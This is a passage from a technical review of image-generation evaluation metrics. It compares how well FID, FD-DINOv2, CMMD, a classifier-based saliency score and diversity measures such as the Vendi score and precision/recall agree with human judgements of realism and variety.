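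Whether extra steps worsen or improve FID depends on the real images used for comparison. FID got worse with COCO, ImageNet and Flickr photographs, but improved with two sets of face portraits, which mostly show a single subject anyway.

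## Whether other feature networks and distances agree better

FID combines a feature network, Inception-v3, with a measure of the distance between two sets of features, the Fréchet distance. Researchers have tried replacing each part. KID replaces only the distance, FD-DINOv2 replaces only the network, and CMMD replaces both. Testing them all against the same human ratings helps to show which part of FID is responsible when its scores don't match human judgement.

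### What the other networks learn

Inception-v3 was trained to classify the main object in a photograph, so its features can omit anything that doesn't help with that. Most of the proposed replacements were trained without class labels, on images alone or on images with captions. Each training task requires a network to keep some kinds of information and allows it to discard others.

SwAV learns by sorting images into clusters, and it has to assign altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops, to the same cluster. A network that does this well has learned to ignore whatever the alterations change. If they include shifts in colour, for example, its features will carry little information about colour, which is a drawback when the features are meant to detect colours that look wrong.

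CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained together to match captions to pictures. Captions name things and seldom mention details such as the texture of a wall, so matching them rarely requires CLIP to encode those details.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives a picture with some patches missing and reconstructs the missing pixels. This requires information about texture and shape everywhere in the picture, but the network does not have to identify what the picture shows.

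DINOv2 combines elements of these approaches. Two networks process different views of the same image, and one learns to predict the other's features. That network also learns to predict the features of hidden patches, which probably leads it to keep information about the whole scene. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, compared with about 1.3 million in ImageNet.

DreamSim combines three networks of these kinds and adjusts them to match people's judgements of which images look alike. People judged how similar the images were rather than how real they looked, and two equally fake pictures can be very similar.

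Stein and colleagues compared Inception-v3 with these five and three others. They first drew heatmaps of the areas that most affect the Fréchet distance, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had done for FID. For images of bedrooms, the Inception-v3 heatmaps concentrated on a single object. The CLIP heatmaps highlighted the main objects or, in portraits, the eyes and lips. The MAE heatmaps were spread over textures and shapes. The DINOv2 heatmaps usually covered the structure of the whole image and also marked the important objects, which Stein and colleagues considered the best balance. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, had much the same faults as Inception-v3.

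The heatmap evidence for DINOv2 depends on judgement, because the heatmaps show where a change would affect the distance but not which areas ought to matter. The researchers also reversed the colours for four of the networks because the result seemed to make more sense. The comparison with human ratings is much better evidence.

### The 2023 comparison with people

Stein and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance in each network's features for their 41 models and compared it with the human error rates. On the three larger datasets, distances based on DINOv2, MAE and a large version of CLIP agreed with the error rates far better than those based on Inception-v3. DreamSim distances did too, except on ImageNet. SwAV, which earlier researchers had proposed as a replacement for Inception-v3, did relatively poorly.

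It is hard to say which property of the better networks made the difference. Stein and colleagues point to large and varied training data, which fits DINOv2 and CLIP. But their MAE did much better than SwAV, although both learned only from ImageNet. MAE is a large vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, while SwAV is a smaller convolutional network, so the study can't separate the effect of the training task from that of the architecture.

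Network size also affects agreement with people within one family. On ImageNet, a small version of CLIP agreed with people much less than the large one did, and the smallest DINOv2 agreed less than the three larger ones. Stein and colleagues chose the second-largest DINOv2, ViT-L/14. It took about 15 minutes to process 50,000 images on one graphics card, compared with about 85 for the largest, and its scores correlated very highly with those of the largest.

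Much of the improvement came from how diffusion models were scored. With Inception-v3, the Fréchet distance gives GANs better scores than diffusion models that people find more realistic, but with DINOv2 it does not. The strongly guided DiT had the worst FID of the ImageNet models and the highest human error rate, but its FD-DINOv2 is very good. That score is still somewhat worse than the one for ordinary DiT, which is less realistic but more varied.

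### The correlations recomputed in 2026

Ristori and colleagues published exact correlations for the same models and human ratings. Perfect agreement would be −1 for every score in the table.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN-Bedroom | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| FD-DINOv2 | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Cubic kernel distance, DINOv2 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
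| Gaussian kernel distance, DINOv2 | −0.93 | −0.46 | −0.95 | −0.79 |
| CMMD (Gaussian kernel, CLIP) | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |
| Fréchet distance, SimCLRv2 | −0.37 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| Cubic kernel distance, SimCLRv2 | −0.38 | 0.47 | −0.28 | 0.30 |

FD-DINOv2 and CMMD both agree significantly with human ratings on three of the four datasets, while FID does so only on CIFAR-10. The clearest gains are on ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom, where FID has no useful relation to the ratings.

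With so few models, even a high correlation is imprecise. To get a 95% interval for the FD-DINOv2 result on ImageNet, one converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly the same everywhere. Leaving out the minus sign for now,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.76}{0.24} = 1.00.$$

The margin of error depends only on the number of models, and for 11 it is $1.96/\sqrt{11-3} = 0.69$. So $z$ lies between about 0.30 and 1.69. Converting back and restoring the sign gives a correlation between −0.29 and −0.93, so the agreement could be weak or nearly perfect. The interval for FID on the same models, −0.30 to 0.79, hardly overlaps with this one, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

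On the FFHQ faces, neither FD-DINOv2 nor CMMD beats FID. The same calculation for nine models gives intervals of −0.87 to 0.25 for FD-DINOv2, −0.76 to 0.54 for CMMD and −0.91 to 0.09 for FID, which overlap too much to tell which of the three is best. FID's figure also depends heavily on one model, the variational autoencoder. Another possible reason that FD-DINOv2 does not beat FID is that only one of the nine models is a diffusion model. The main advantage of DINOv2 may be that it ranks diffusion models correctly against GANs, which would make little difference here.

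### Changing the distance and changing the network

The table shows the effects of changing the distance and changing the network separately. With DINOv2 features, replacing the Fréchet distance with KID's cubic kernel distance changes no correlation by more than 0.03. Stein and colleagues found that the two distances also ranked the models in nearly the same order with the other networks. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 while keeping the Fréchet distance moves the ImageNet correlation from 0.37 to −0.76.

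However, using a newer network does not guarantee better agreement with human judgement. SimCLRv2 learns without labels by making the features of two altered versions of the same picture similar and the features of different pictures dissimilar. The Fréchet distance computed from its features correlates with human judgement in the wrong direction on ImageNet and FFHQ, and agrees with it far less than the Inception-v3 distance does on CIFAR-10.

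Jayasumana and colleagues, who proposed CMMD in *Rethinking FID* (2024), considered the distance more important. They argued that neural network features do not have the Gaussian shape that the Fréchet distance assumes, and showed cases in which FID improved as they distorted images more. But CMMD changes both the network, from Inception-v3 to CLIP, and the distance, so its better agreement with people doesn't show that the Gaussian assumption was the problem. The Fréchet and cubic kernel distances gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the assumption wasn't the main problem.

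The Gaussian kernel in CMMD is a partial exception. When Ristori and colleagues applied it to DINOv2 features, the correlation improved from −0.50 to −0.79 on FFHQ but weakened from −0.76 to −0.46 on ImageNet. This kernel gives two images with features $u$ and $v$ a similarity of

$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Ristori and colleagues kept $\sigma$ at 10, as in CMMD. Two images whose features are 1 apart then have a similarity of 0.995, and two that are 30 apart have a similarity of about 0.01. In a network whose features lie close together, nearly all pairs count as similar. In a network with widely spread features, only close neighbours count. The same width can therefore define quite different scores for CLIP and DINOv2, and a width chosen for DINOv2 might have given other results.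 With nine and eleven models, some of the difference may also be chance. Ristori and colleagues conclude that neither kind of distance is better in general.

### Scores fitted to the task

DINOv2 and CLIP were not trained to judge generated images, and some researchers have tried to fit a score to realism more directly. In 2019, *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* used regression to predict human realism labels from Inception-v3 features. *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism*, from the same year, used features from an intermediate layer of Inception-v3 to evaluate generated pictures of floods. A regression trained on human labels learns from the flaws in the labelled images, and later generators may produce different flaws.

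Ristori and colleagues avoid both pretrained networks and human labels. For each generator, they train a new classifier to tell its images from real ones, using 45,000 of each. More realistic images should be harder to classify. In practice, such classifiers are often almost perfect even when people struggle to tell the images apart, so accuracy alone does not distinguish the generators well.

The classifiers succeed by learning the quirks of one generator. On average, those trained on one face generator identified 99.5% of that generator's faces as fake, but only 0.03% of the faces from the other generators.

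To get more information, the researchers measure how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's decision. They change a baseline image gradually into the actual picture and add up the effect of each pixel along the way. The median over all pixels, averaged over the images and multiplied by a scaling constant, gives a saliency value $s$. With $a$ for the classifier's accuracy, the saliency-accuracy score (SAS) is

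$$\mathrm{SAS} = a + a^{100}(1-s),$$

and a lower score is better. The exponent of 100 makes saliency irrelevant unless the classifier is nearly perfect. At 95% accuracy, $a^{100}$ is 0.006 and the score is practically equal to the accuracy. At 99% it is 0.37, and at 99.9% it is 0.90.

SAS's correlations with human error rates are −0.77 on CIFAR-10, −0.69 on ImageNet, −0.96 on LSUN-Bedroom and −0.90 on FFHQ. All four are significant, while none of the existing scores in the comparison correlates significantly on every dataset. SAS does much better than FD-DINOv2 on FFHQ faces, but worse than FD-DINOv2 on ImageNet and worse than even FID on CIFAR-10. A variant that replaces accuracy with how often each classifier recognises fakes from other generators also agrees significantly with people on all four datasets, but it requires images from several generators.

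These results probably overstate how well SAS would do on new generators, because its design depends on the ratings used to test it. SAS treats higher saliency as better, although one might expect glaring flaws to raise saliency. The researchers justify this by showing that, for most of these generators, saliency rises with the human error rate. They also tried eight ways of summarising the pixel values and chose the median because it worked best. With the mean, the maximum or the entropy, the ImageNet correlation is no longer significant. The scaling constant is 10 for the classifier used on the larger datasets and 0.1 for the smaller classifier used on CIFAR-10.

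Agreement with people was weaker when Ristori and colleagues used a vision transformer as the classifier, and explanation methods that produce coarse heatmaps did not work reliably. The choice of exponent seems to matter less, since the correlations stayed significant across the values they tried.

The bedroom comparison may not be entirely fair. The paper lists seven bedroom generators with their own classifiers, leaving out the consistency model, but FID's correlation of about −0.15 matches the value for all eight original models. If the list is right, SAS and FID were tested on different sets of models. Without the consistency model, which had a low human error rate and the worst FID, FID's correlation would be about +0.31.

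Ristori and colleagues also used their classifiers as feature networks for the Fréchet distance. Correlations ranged from −0.32 on ImageNet to −0.83 on CIFAR-10, and most were weaker than with DINOv2. One likely problem is that each generator has its own classifier, so the distances for two generators are on different scales.

SAS takes about 35 minutes per generator, compared with 25 for FD-DINOv2. SAS could be most useful for medical scans or other images unlike those DINOv2 was trained on, but it would first need testing against human ratings that were not used to design it.

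### One set of ratings behind most of the evidence

The case for FD-DINOv2 has a similar weakness, because its agreement with human ratings was reported on the same ratings used to choose it. Stein and colleagues compared nine networks and recommended the one that agreed best with those ratings and had the most sensible-looking heatmaps. The 2026 correlations also use these ratings. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of 100 million captioned training images with FD-DINOv2 as its main score, too cited the 2023 study as evidence that the score matches human judgement better than FID.

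Picking the best of several candidates makes the winner look better than it is. If none of the eight alternatives to Inception-v3 were related to human ratings, and their results were independent, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one agreed significantly with people on ImageNet. The chance that at least one agreed significantly on both ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom would be about 0.5%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for DINOv2's success as a whole, but it could easily explain the difference between DINOv2 and CLIP or MAE.

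The ratings also reflect one way of questioning people. Yang and colleagues, whose participants had no practice, got a quite different ranking of the ImageNet models included in both studies, so no score can agree closely with both rankings. All 41 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ratings don't show how well FD-DINOv2 ranks the generators developers compare today.

FD-DINOv2 has one advantage over FID that can be shown without human ratings. Several recent ImageNet generators score better than held-out real photographs on FID, but Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that none of those they tested did so on FD-DINOv2, not even the ones trained with DINOv2 features. Generators can therefore still improve on FD-DINOv2, although this doesn't prove that a better score would reflect improvements people would see.

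### Which DINOv2, and how many images

FD-DINOv2 is not fully standardised, because DINOv2 comes in four sizes, each with or without registers. Registers are extra elements that later researchers added to remove abnormally large values from the model's feature maps. Chandrasegaran and colleagues computed the score with all eight versions. In the three smaller sizes, the versions with registers had a much narrower range of feature values and consistently gave lower scores. One paper may therefore report a lower FD-DINOv2 than another only because it used a different version.

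The eight versions ranked generators similarly but not identically. For five ImageNet generators, Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all rankings are the same, was 0.795. That is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.77 between two versions, slightly lower than if their rankings differed only by swapping two separate pairs of neighbouring generators. The average Pearson correlation was 0.847, but that calculation included the real validation photographs, which all versions should place well ahead of the generators. Chandrasegaran and colleagues left to future work the question of how well the versions with registers match human judgement.

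Stein and colleagues recommend tracking progress with a smaller DINOv2, which needs about a quarter of the compute, and reporting the final result with the larger one. That is reasonable as long as nobody compares scores from one model with scores from the other.

Like FID, FD-DINOv2 depends on the number of images. Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared real images from their collection with a million other real images from the same source, so the true distance should be almost zero. The score was 7.44 with 50,000 images, 2.37 with 200,000, and 1.19 with all 100 million. At 50,000 images, the covariance term contributed 7.40 of the 7.44, and the difference between the averages contributed only 0.04. The error is small compared with the 76.25 that their own generator scored, but it will matter more as generators improve.

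### Dependence on the real images

Every score in the table compares generated images with a particular set of real ones. For FID, the choice of that set can determine whether extra denoising steps appear to improve or worsen the images. Lee and Pak (2026) tested whether using another network or distance removes this problem in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*.

They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps to imitate six image collections. More steps generally improved ImageReward, their stand-in for human judgement. FID also improved with more steps on two sets of faces (FFHQ and CelebA-HQ), but it got worse on three sets of varied photographs (COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet). The result for MJHQ-30K fell in between.

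Lee and Pak tried to predict this from how densely each collection fills the feature space. For each real image $x_i$ they found the distance $d_{80}(x_i)$ to its 80th-nearest neighbour, and averaged over all $n$ images:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log d_{80}(x_i).$$

The two face collections are the densest, at −2.36 and −2.48 (typical distances of about 11 and 12). The others lie between −2.67 and −2.80 (about 14 to 16). FID was more likely to improve with extra steps in denser collections, and density explained 71% of the variation between collections.

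When Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID or FD-DINOv2, the effect of extra steps still differed significantly between collections. Density explained 76% of the variation for KID and 83% for FD-DINOv2. A developer who used FD-DINOv2 to choose the number of steps could therefore reach different conclusions with faces than with everyday scenes, even with the same generator.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. Two of the six collections contain faces and the other four are varied, so almost any property that distinguishes faces from other pictures would predict the results about as well as density does. Lee and Pak also tested only one generator and relied on ImageReward, so human viewers might not have seen the same improvement with every collection. The advice to report which real images a score used, and how varied they are, does not depend on the explanation.

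### Training on the replacement scores

If developers adopt a new score, they will start to train for it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* gives an idea of what happens then. It trained copies of one ImageNet generator to lower the Fréchet distance in different networks. The table divides each distance by the value for real validation photographs, so 1 means the generated images are as close to the training photographs as those real ones are. SigLIP, like CLIP, is a network trained on captioned images. No copy was trained to lower the distance in CLIP, so the CLIP column is an outside check.

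| Network used in training | Inception-v3 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Training on DINOv2 cut the DINOv2 distance (FD-DINOv2) by 79%, but the CLIP distance by only 32% and the MAE distance by 21%. Some of the gain therefore carried over to other networks, but FD-DINOv2 alone would have greatly overstated it. Training on Inception-v3 cut the CLIP distance by only 10%.

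In the study's test with people, generators trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together beat the originals in all three families but still lost to real photographs. A score averaged over six networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP, also ranks the photographs first, at 1 against 1.89 for the best generator, whereas FID does not. The study supports training on several networks at once, but it doesn't show whether people would notice an improvement from training on DINOv2 alone.

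Training a generator for too long on one network's features can make its images worse. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*. In one experiment, they left a generator unchanged and searched for one noise pattern to add to all its images. The best pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was clearly visible. In another, they kept training a generator on Inception-v3 features from step 50,000 to 75,000. The Inception-v3 distance fell by a further 29.4%, while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

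An average over several networks is also misleading when it includes the networks used in training. Gao and colleagues report that, for a generator trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE, the average score over six networks fell by 65%, from 15.65 to 5.53. Over the three networks not used in training, which include DINOv2, it fell by 44%, from 15.06 to 8.45.

Their remedy is to add a feature network that keeps learning. It repeatedly adjusts its features to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible, and the generator then learns to reduce that distance, much as in a GAN. Doubling all the features makes the Fréchet distance four times as large, so the network could increase the distance just by scaling its features up. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real images always have the same spread. For the same generator,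 the average over the three unused networks fell further, from 8.45 to 6.03. Gao and colleagues also show example images with fewer visible flaws, though these are weaker evidence than a blind comparison by human raters.

A generator can gain from a feature network without training on the score, as Projected GAN probably did with ImageNet features. Some recent text-to-image models go further and generate a picture's features first, then turn them into pixels. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (Seri, Malnick and Avidan, 2026) works with three of them: SeFi-Image, which uses DINOv2 features; SVG-T2I, which uses features from DINOv2's successor, DINOv3; and Scale-RAE, which uses SigLIP-2 features. FD-DINOv2 would compare SeFi-Image's pictures with real ones using features closely related to those the model learned to produce. A good score could mean that the pictures are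 realistic, or only that they reproduce the features DINOv2 extracts.

The rules of the GPIC benchmark are meant to limit this problem. Chandrasegaran and colleagues strongly discourage using DINOv2 features or related training objectives. Developers who do so must disclose it, and their results are treated as non-standard. A second reason for the rule is that DINOv2 may have been trained on some of the benchmark's test images. For other large pretrained networks, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP, the rules only encourage disclosure.

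## Whether scores capture the diversity people see

The human ratings used so far to test FID and its replacements measure only realism, but the scores also depend on diversity. A model whose images are too similar can have a worse FID than their realism would suggest, and the worse score is then correct. To find out whether this explains why FID differs from human ratings, researchers need to measure diversity separately.

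People can't easily judge a generator's diversity, partly because small samples often miss rare kinds of image. Suppose that 2% of the real photographs in a bedroom dataset show a bunk bed and a generator never produces one. A viewer who looks at nine of its images will find no bunk bed, but nine real photographs would also contain none 83% of the time ($0.98^9$). Even 100 real photographs would contain none 13% of the time. The viewer would also have to know that 2% of the real photographs show a bunk bed, which nobody can learn from looking at a few of them.

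### The Vendi score

Stein and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022. It estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. A feature network turns each of $n$ images into a list of features, and a similarity function compares every pair, giving 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common. The results fill an $n$ by $n$ table $K$. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which always add up to 1, the score is

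$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. If all 100 images in a set are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If the 100 images have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 0.01 and the score is 100. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 different images.

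A simpler measure is the average distance between pairs of images. Passaro and colleagues use it with DreamSim features to check how much variety a text-to-image model loses when they tune it for higher reward. But the average can hide a large difference that a viewer would see at once. Suppose one generator alternates between two unrelated images, while another produces 100 different images, where every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The average distance is about 0.5 for both, but the Vendi score for 100 images is 2 for the first generator and about 19 for the second.

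The Vendi score uses no real images, so it measures how varied a set is but not whether it varies in the way real images do. A generator of random noise could score well. The score also can't exceed the number of images. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) uses it to track how guidance reduces variety in a DiT model. That paper computes the score from 256 images per class, while Stein and colleagues used 100, so their values are not comparable.

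### The strongly guided DiT

Stein and colleagues ran DiT on ImageNet with its usual guidance setting of 1.5 and again with a setting of 4. They computed the Vendi score for each of the 1,000 classes and averaged the results, then computed it for 50,000 images from all classes together.

| Images | Per class, Inception-v3 | Per class, DINOv2 | All classes, Inception-v3 | All classes, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
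| Real photographs | 6.04 | 15.93 | 88.57 | 762.52 |
| DiT, usual guidance | 5.50 | 14.17 | 89.03 | 688.53 |
| DiT, strong guidance | 3.25 | 5.61 | 129.92 | 671.54 |

In DINOv2 features, 100 real photographs of one class are about as diverse as 16 distinct images. Ordinary DiT comes close with 14, but strong guidance cuts this by 60%, to fewer than 6. Guidance also raises FID from 2.80 to 17.24, even though the guided model has the highest human error rate on ImageNet, 33.0%. The guided model has lost most of its variety within each class, so FID's penalty is at least partly deserved.

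The size of the penalty is harder to defend. FID ranks the strongly guided DiT last, well behind the next-worst model, ADM (11.84), whereas its FD-DINOv2 only rises from 79.36 to 99.16, which still places it second. Which ranking is better depends on how much realism a user would give up for diversity. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 emphasises realism more than diversity. Some of its better agreement with realism ratings may therefore come from giving less weight to diversity, and not only from measuring realism more accurately.

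The Vendi score can rank diversity incorrectly when it is computed over all classes together. With Inception-v3 features, the strongly guided images score as more diverse than the real photographs. Stronger guidance probably makes the classes more distinct, which outweighs the loss of diversity within each class. Stein and colleagues therefore rely on the per-class score. The score also depends on the network used to extract features. With MAE features, 50,000 ImageNet photographs count as only 1.15 different images.

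### GigaGAN and the other ImageNet models

Low diversity can explain the FID of the strongly guided DiT, but not the general pattern. Even without that model, FID has almost no correlation with the ImageNet ratings.

GigaGAN is the clearest counterexample. Its FID of 4.16 is better than those of four diffusion models: LDM (4.29) and three versions of ADM (4.75, 5.58 and 11.84). Yet people made errors on only 21.2% of images in the GigaGAN test, compared with 24.8% to 30.9% in the tests of those four. Variety does not seem to explain GigaGAN's better FID, because its per-class Vendi scores are much further from those of real photographs than most diffusion models' scores are. FID therefore ranks GigaGAN above models that do better on realism and, in most of these comparisons, probably on diversity as well. The difference in FID is negligible for LDM but not for the basic ADM.

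Stein and colleagues based the comparison on DINOv2 features, the same ones they recommend for the replacement score, which weakens this argument. Inception-v3 may capture kinds of variety that DINOv2 does not. The per-class analysis also covers only ImageNet, so it can't show why FID misranks models of bedrooms or faces.

### Whether people mistake rare images for fakes

If people took unusual pictures for fakes, human error rates would unfairly penalize diverse models, for example when a generator produced a realistic but strange bedroom. Stein and colleagues used the real photographs to test whether people make this mistake.

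They computed a rarity score for each photograph and correlated it with the share of people who had called the photograph fake. The score uses spheres around the real images, as precision does. A photograph's rarity is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains it. Spheres are large where real images are sparse, so unusual photographs get high scores.

On ImageNet and FFHQ, the correlations were practically zero, between −0.03 and 0.01. On LSUN-Bedroom they were about 0.1, and on CIFAR-10 they were 0.06 with DINOv2 features and 0.28 with Inception-v3 features. The researchers attributed the correlations on these last two datasets to faults in the data. Some of the bedroom pictures in LSUN are computer renderings, and CIFAR-10 includes drawings and poor-quality pictures, so people had good reason to call them fake. After removing the 6% of pictures that people most often called fake,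 the researchers found no significant correlation for bedrooms.

That last step is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing pictures according to people's answers would shrink almost any correlation with those answers. On CIFAR-10, the Inception-v3 correlation was still 0.22 after the removal. The rarity score is also undefined for pictures that fall outside every sphere. Between 7% and 30% of the photographs did, and these are presumably the most unusual ones. Still, a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation between pictures, far too little to explain why people rated ADM's bedrooms so much more realistic than those of Diffusion-Projected GAN.

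### Precision and recall do not match their labels

Researchers often report precision as a measure of realism and recall as a measure of diversity. Two later scores have the same division of labour. Density counts how many real images' spheres contain each generated image, and coverage is the share of real images whose own sphere contains at least one generated image. If the labels were right, precision and density should follow the human error rate closely, while recall and coverage would have no particular reason to. Ristori and colleagues found something close to the reverse in DINOv2 features:

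| Score | Usual label | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN-Bedroom | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | realism | −0.71 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| Density | realism | −0.86 | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Recall | diversity | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Coverage | diversity | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Perfect agreement with people would be +1 for all four scores. On CIFAR-10, models with higher precision look less realistic. ResFlow, an older kind of generator called a normalizing flow, has the lowest human error rate of the 13 models (8.8%) but the highest precision (0.87), and its recall is 0.01. PFGM++, one of the two most realistic models, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.71.

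Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*. Suppose the features of all real images lie at distance 1 from a central point, and those of all generated images lie at distance $R$ from that point. With only two features, the images form two circles, and precision and recall are both high when $R$ is close to 1.

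With thousands of features, two randomly chosen directions are almost exactly at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, two real images are then about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the spheres around real images have a radius of nearly $\sqrt{2}$. A real and a generated image are about $\sqrt{1+R^2}$ apart. The generated image therefore falls inside the spheres when

$$\sqrt{1+R^2} < \sqrt{2}, \quad \text{that is, when } R < 1.$$

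Precision is close to 1 for generated images anywhere inside the real shell, even at its centre, and close to 0 for those slightly outside it. Recall is close to 0 for generated images inside the shell and close to 1 for those outside, because the spheres around generated images have a radius of about $R\sqrt{2}$. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove a version of this for real images on such a shell as the number of features grows. Real feature sets have more complicated shapes, but they report the same asymmetry with CelebA and CIFAR-10 images.

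This would account for ResFlow's scores. Vague, poorly formed pictures probably have features close to the average of the real ones, which gives their generators high precision and almost no recall. As the pictures improve, their features move away from that average and recall rises, whether or not the model covers more kinds of picture.

A simpler explanation for recall's high correlations is that better generators improve in both realism and variety. This may well be partly true, but it can't explain why precision correlates in the wrong direction on CIFAR-10. The labels work better when comparing two settings of the same model. Strong guidance raised DiT's precision from 0.93 to 0.99 and lowered its recall from 0.84 to 0.60. Coverage, however, went from 0.94 to 0.95, so it did not reflect the loss of variety. This also follows from the geometric argument, because coverage saturates when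 the generated images lie inside the shell of real images.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed suggest reporting the smaller of recall and coverage, since the two err in opposite directions. For the strongly guided DiT, that would be the recall of 0.60. *Position* (Räisä and colleagues, 2025) runs the existing scores for realism and diversity through simple checks with exact pass criteria, and every score fails many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) tests modified versions of density and coverage on the same checks. The checks use only synthetic data, so passing them would not show that a score matches the variety people see.

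### Looking for duplicates

People can at least recognise when two pictures are practically the same. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, built a test on this. It uses the birthday paradox, which is that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, duplicates in a small batch of images suggest that the generator can produce only a limited number of distinct images.

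The researchers draw a batch of images, let a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and look at those pairs for duplicates. They repeat this with new batches to find the size at which at least half of the batches contain a duplicate. If a generator makes $N$ different images equally often, the chance of at least one duplicate among $m$ images is about

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2N}\right).$$

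Setting $P$ to one half gives $N = m^2/(2\ln 2)$, or about $0.72\,m^2$. DCGAN, an early GAN trained on CelebA faces, reached this probability at a batch size of about 400, so $N$ is about 115,000. Arora and Zhang round this up to $m^2$, or 160,000. Both figures are below the size of CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs. Batches of 640 contained duplicates 90% of the time, which gives an $N$ of about 89,000, reasonably close to the first estimate. Another GAN, ALI, reached a probability of one half at a batch size of 1,000, which suggests between 700,000 and a million different faces.

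The number of different images a model can make can also vary greatly between classes. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, finding duplicate ships or birds took batches of 500, but batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs. By the formula, the GAN could make about 180,000 different ships but only about 1,800 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 car pictures in the dataset. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the GAN was not simply copying.

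The estimate depends on the generator producing each of its images equally often. If one image makes up 10% of the output and the rest never repeat, a batch of 20 will contain that image at least twice about 61% of the time, even though the generator can produce an unlimited number of different images. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would itself be a fault. The computer may also miss duplicates, which would make the estimate too high.

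The test needs sharp images. Faces from a variational autoencoder were too blurry for anyone to tell whether two were the same. For bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which made up 43 of 900 samples. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human check with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and estimated about 60,000 different faces from batches of 250. That figure isn't comparable with Arora and Zhang's, because FaceNet matches faces of the same person, while a human viewer may look for the same picture. With either check, the test estimates how many different images a generator can produce but doesn't show whether they cover the real data, since a generator could produce a million different portraits and still leave out everyone who wears glasses.

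### Comparing small sets side by side

Most recent studies show people two small sets of images and ask which is more varied. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), participants compared grids of four images for 80 simple prompts, with ten votes for each pair of grids. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) used 50 prompts and ten people with experience of judging generated images, and asked about diversity and quality separately. In *ELROND* (2026), 40 people made 764 comparisons and gave separate answers for quality, diversity and creativity. Asking separately makes people less likely to call a set more diverse just because they like it better.

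These studies used people to compare ways of generating images. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, also used people to test scores. They showed 29 participants nine real ImageNet photographs of one class and nine generated images from each of two models, chosen from StyleGAN-XL, BigGAN and LDM, and asked which set better matched the diversity of the real ones. The real photographs gave participants at least some idea of the variety to expect. Each participant judged 20 classes.

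The researchers then correlated the majority's choices with those implied by each score. Recall and coverage, the two scores labelled "diversity", both reached only 0.29, while FID reached 0.50, KID 0.60 and density 0.70. If the choices divide evenly between the two sides, a score with correlation $r$ agrees with the majority in a share $(1+r)/2$ of cases, so recall would match it in about 13 of 20 classes, FID in 15 and density in 17. With so few classes, these differences could easily be due to chance. Recall and coverage also fall short of the correlation of about 0.44 needed for significance with 20 cases.

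Lu and colleagues' own score, R-SaD, had a correlation of 1.0. It measures whether objects appear in the same parts of the picture as in real photographs. But they had used R-SaD to select the classes, and each comparison was between a model with a high value and one with a lower value. The result shows that people notice strong differences in where objects appear, but it is weak evidence of how well the score would do on classes chosen at random.

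### Counting the values of a named attribute

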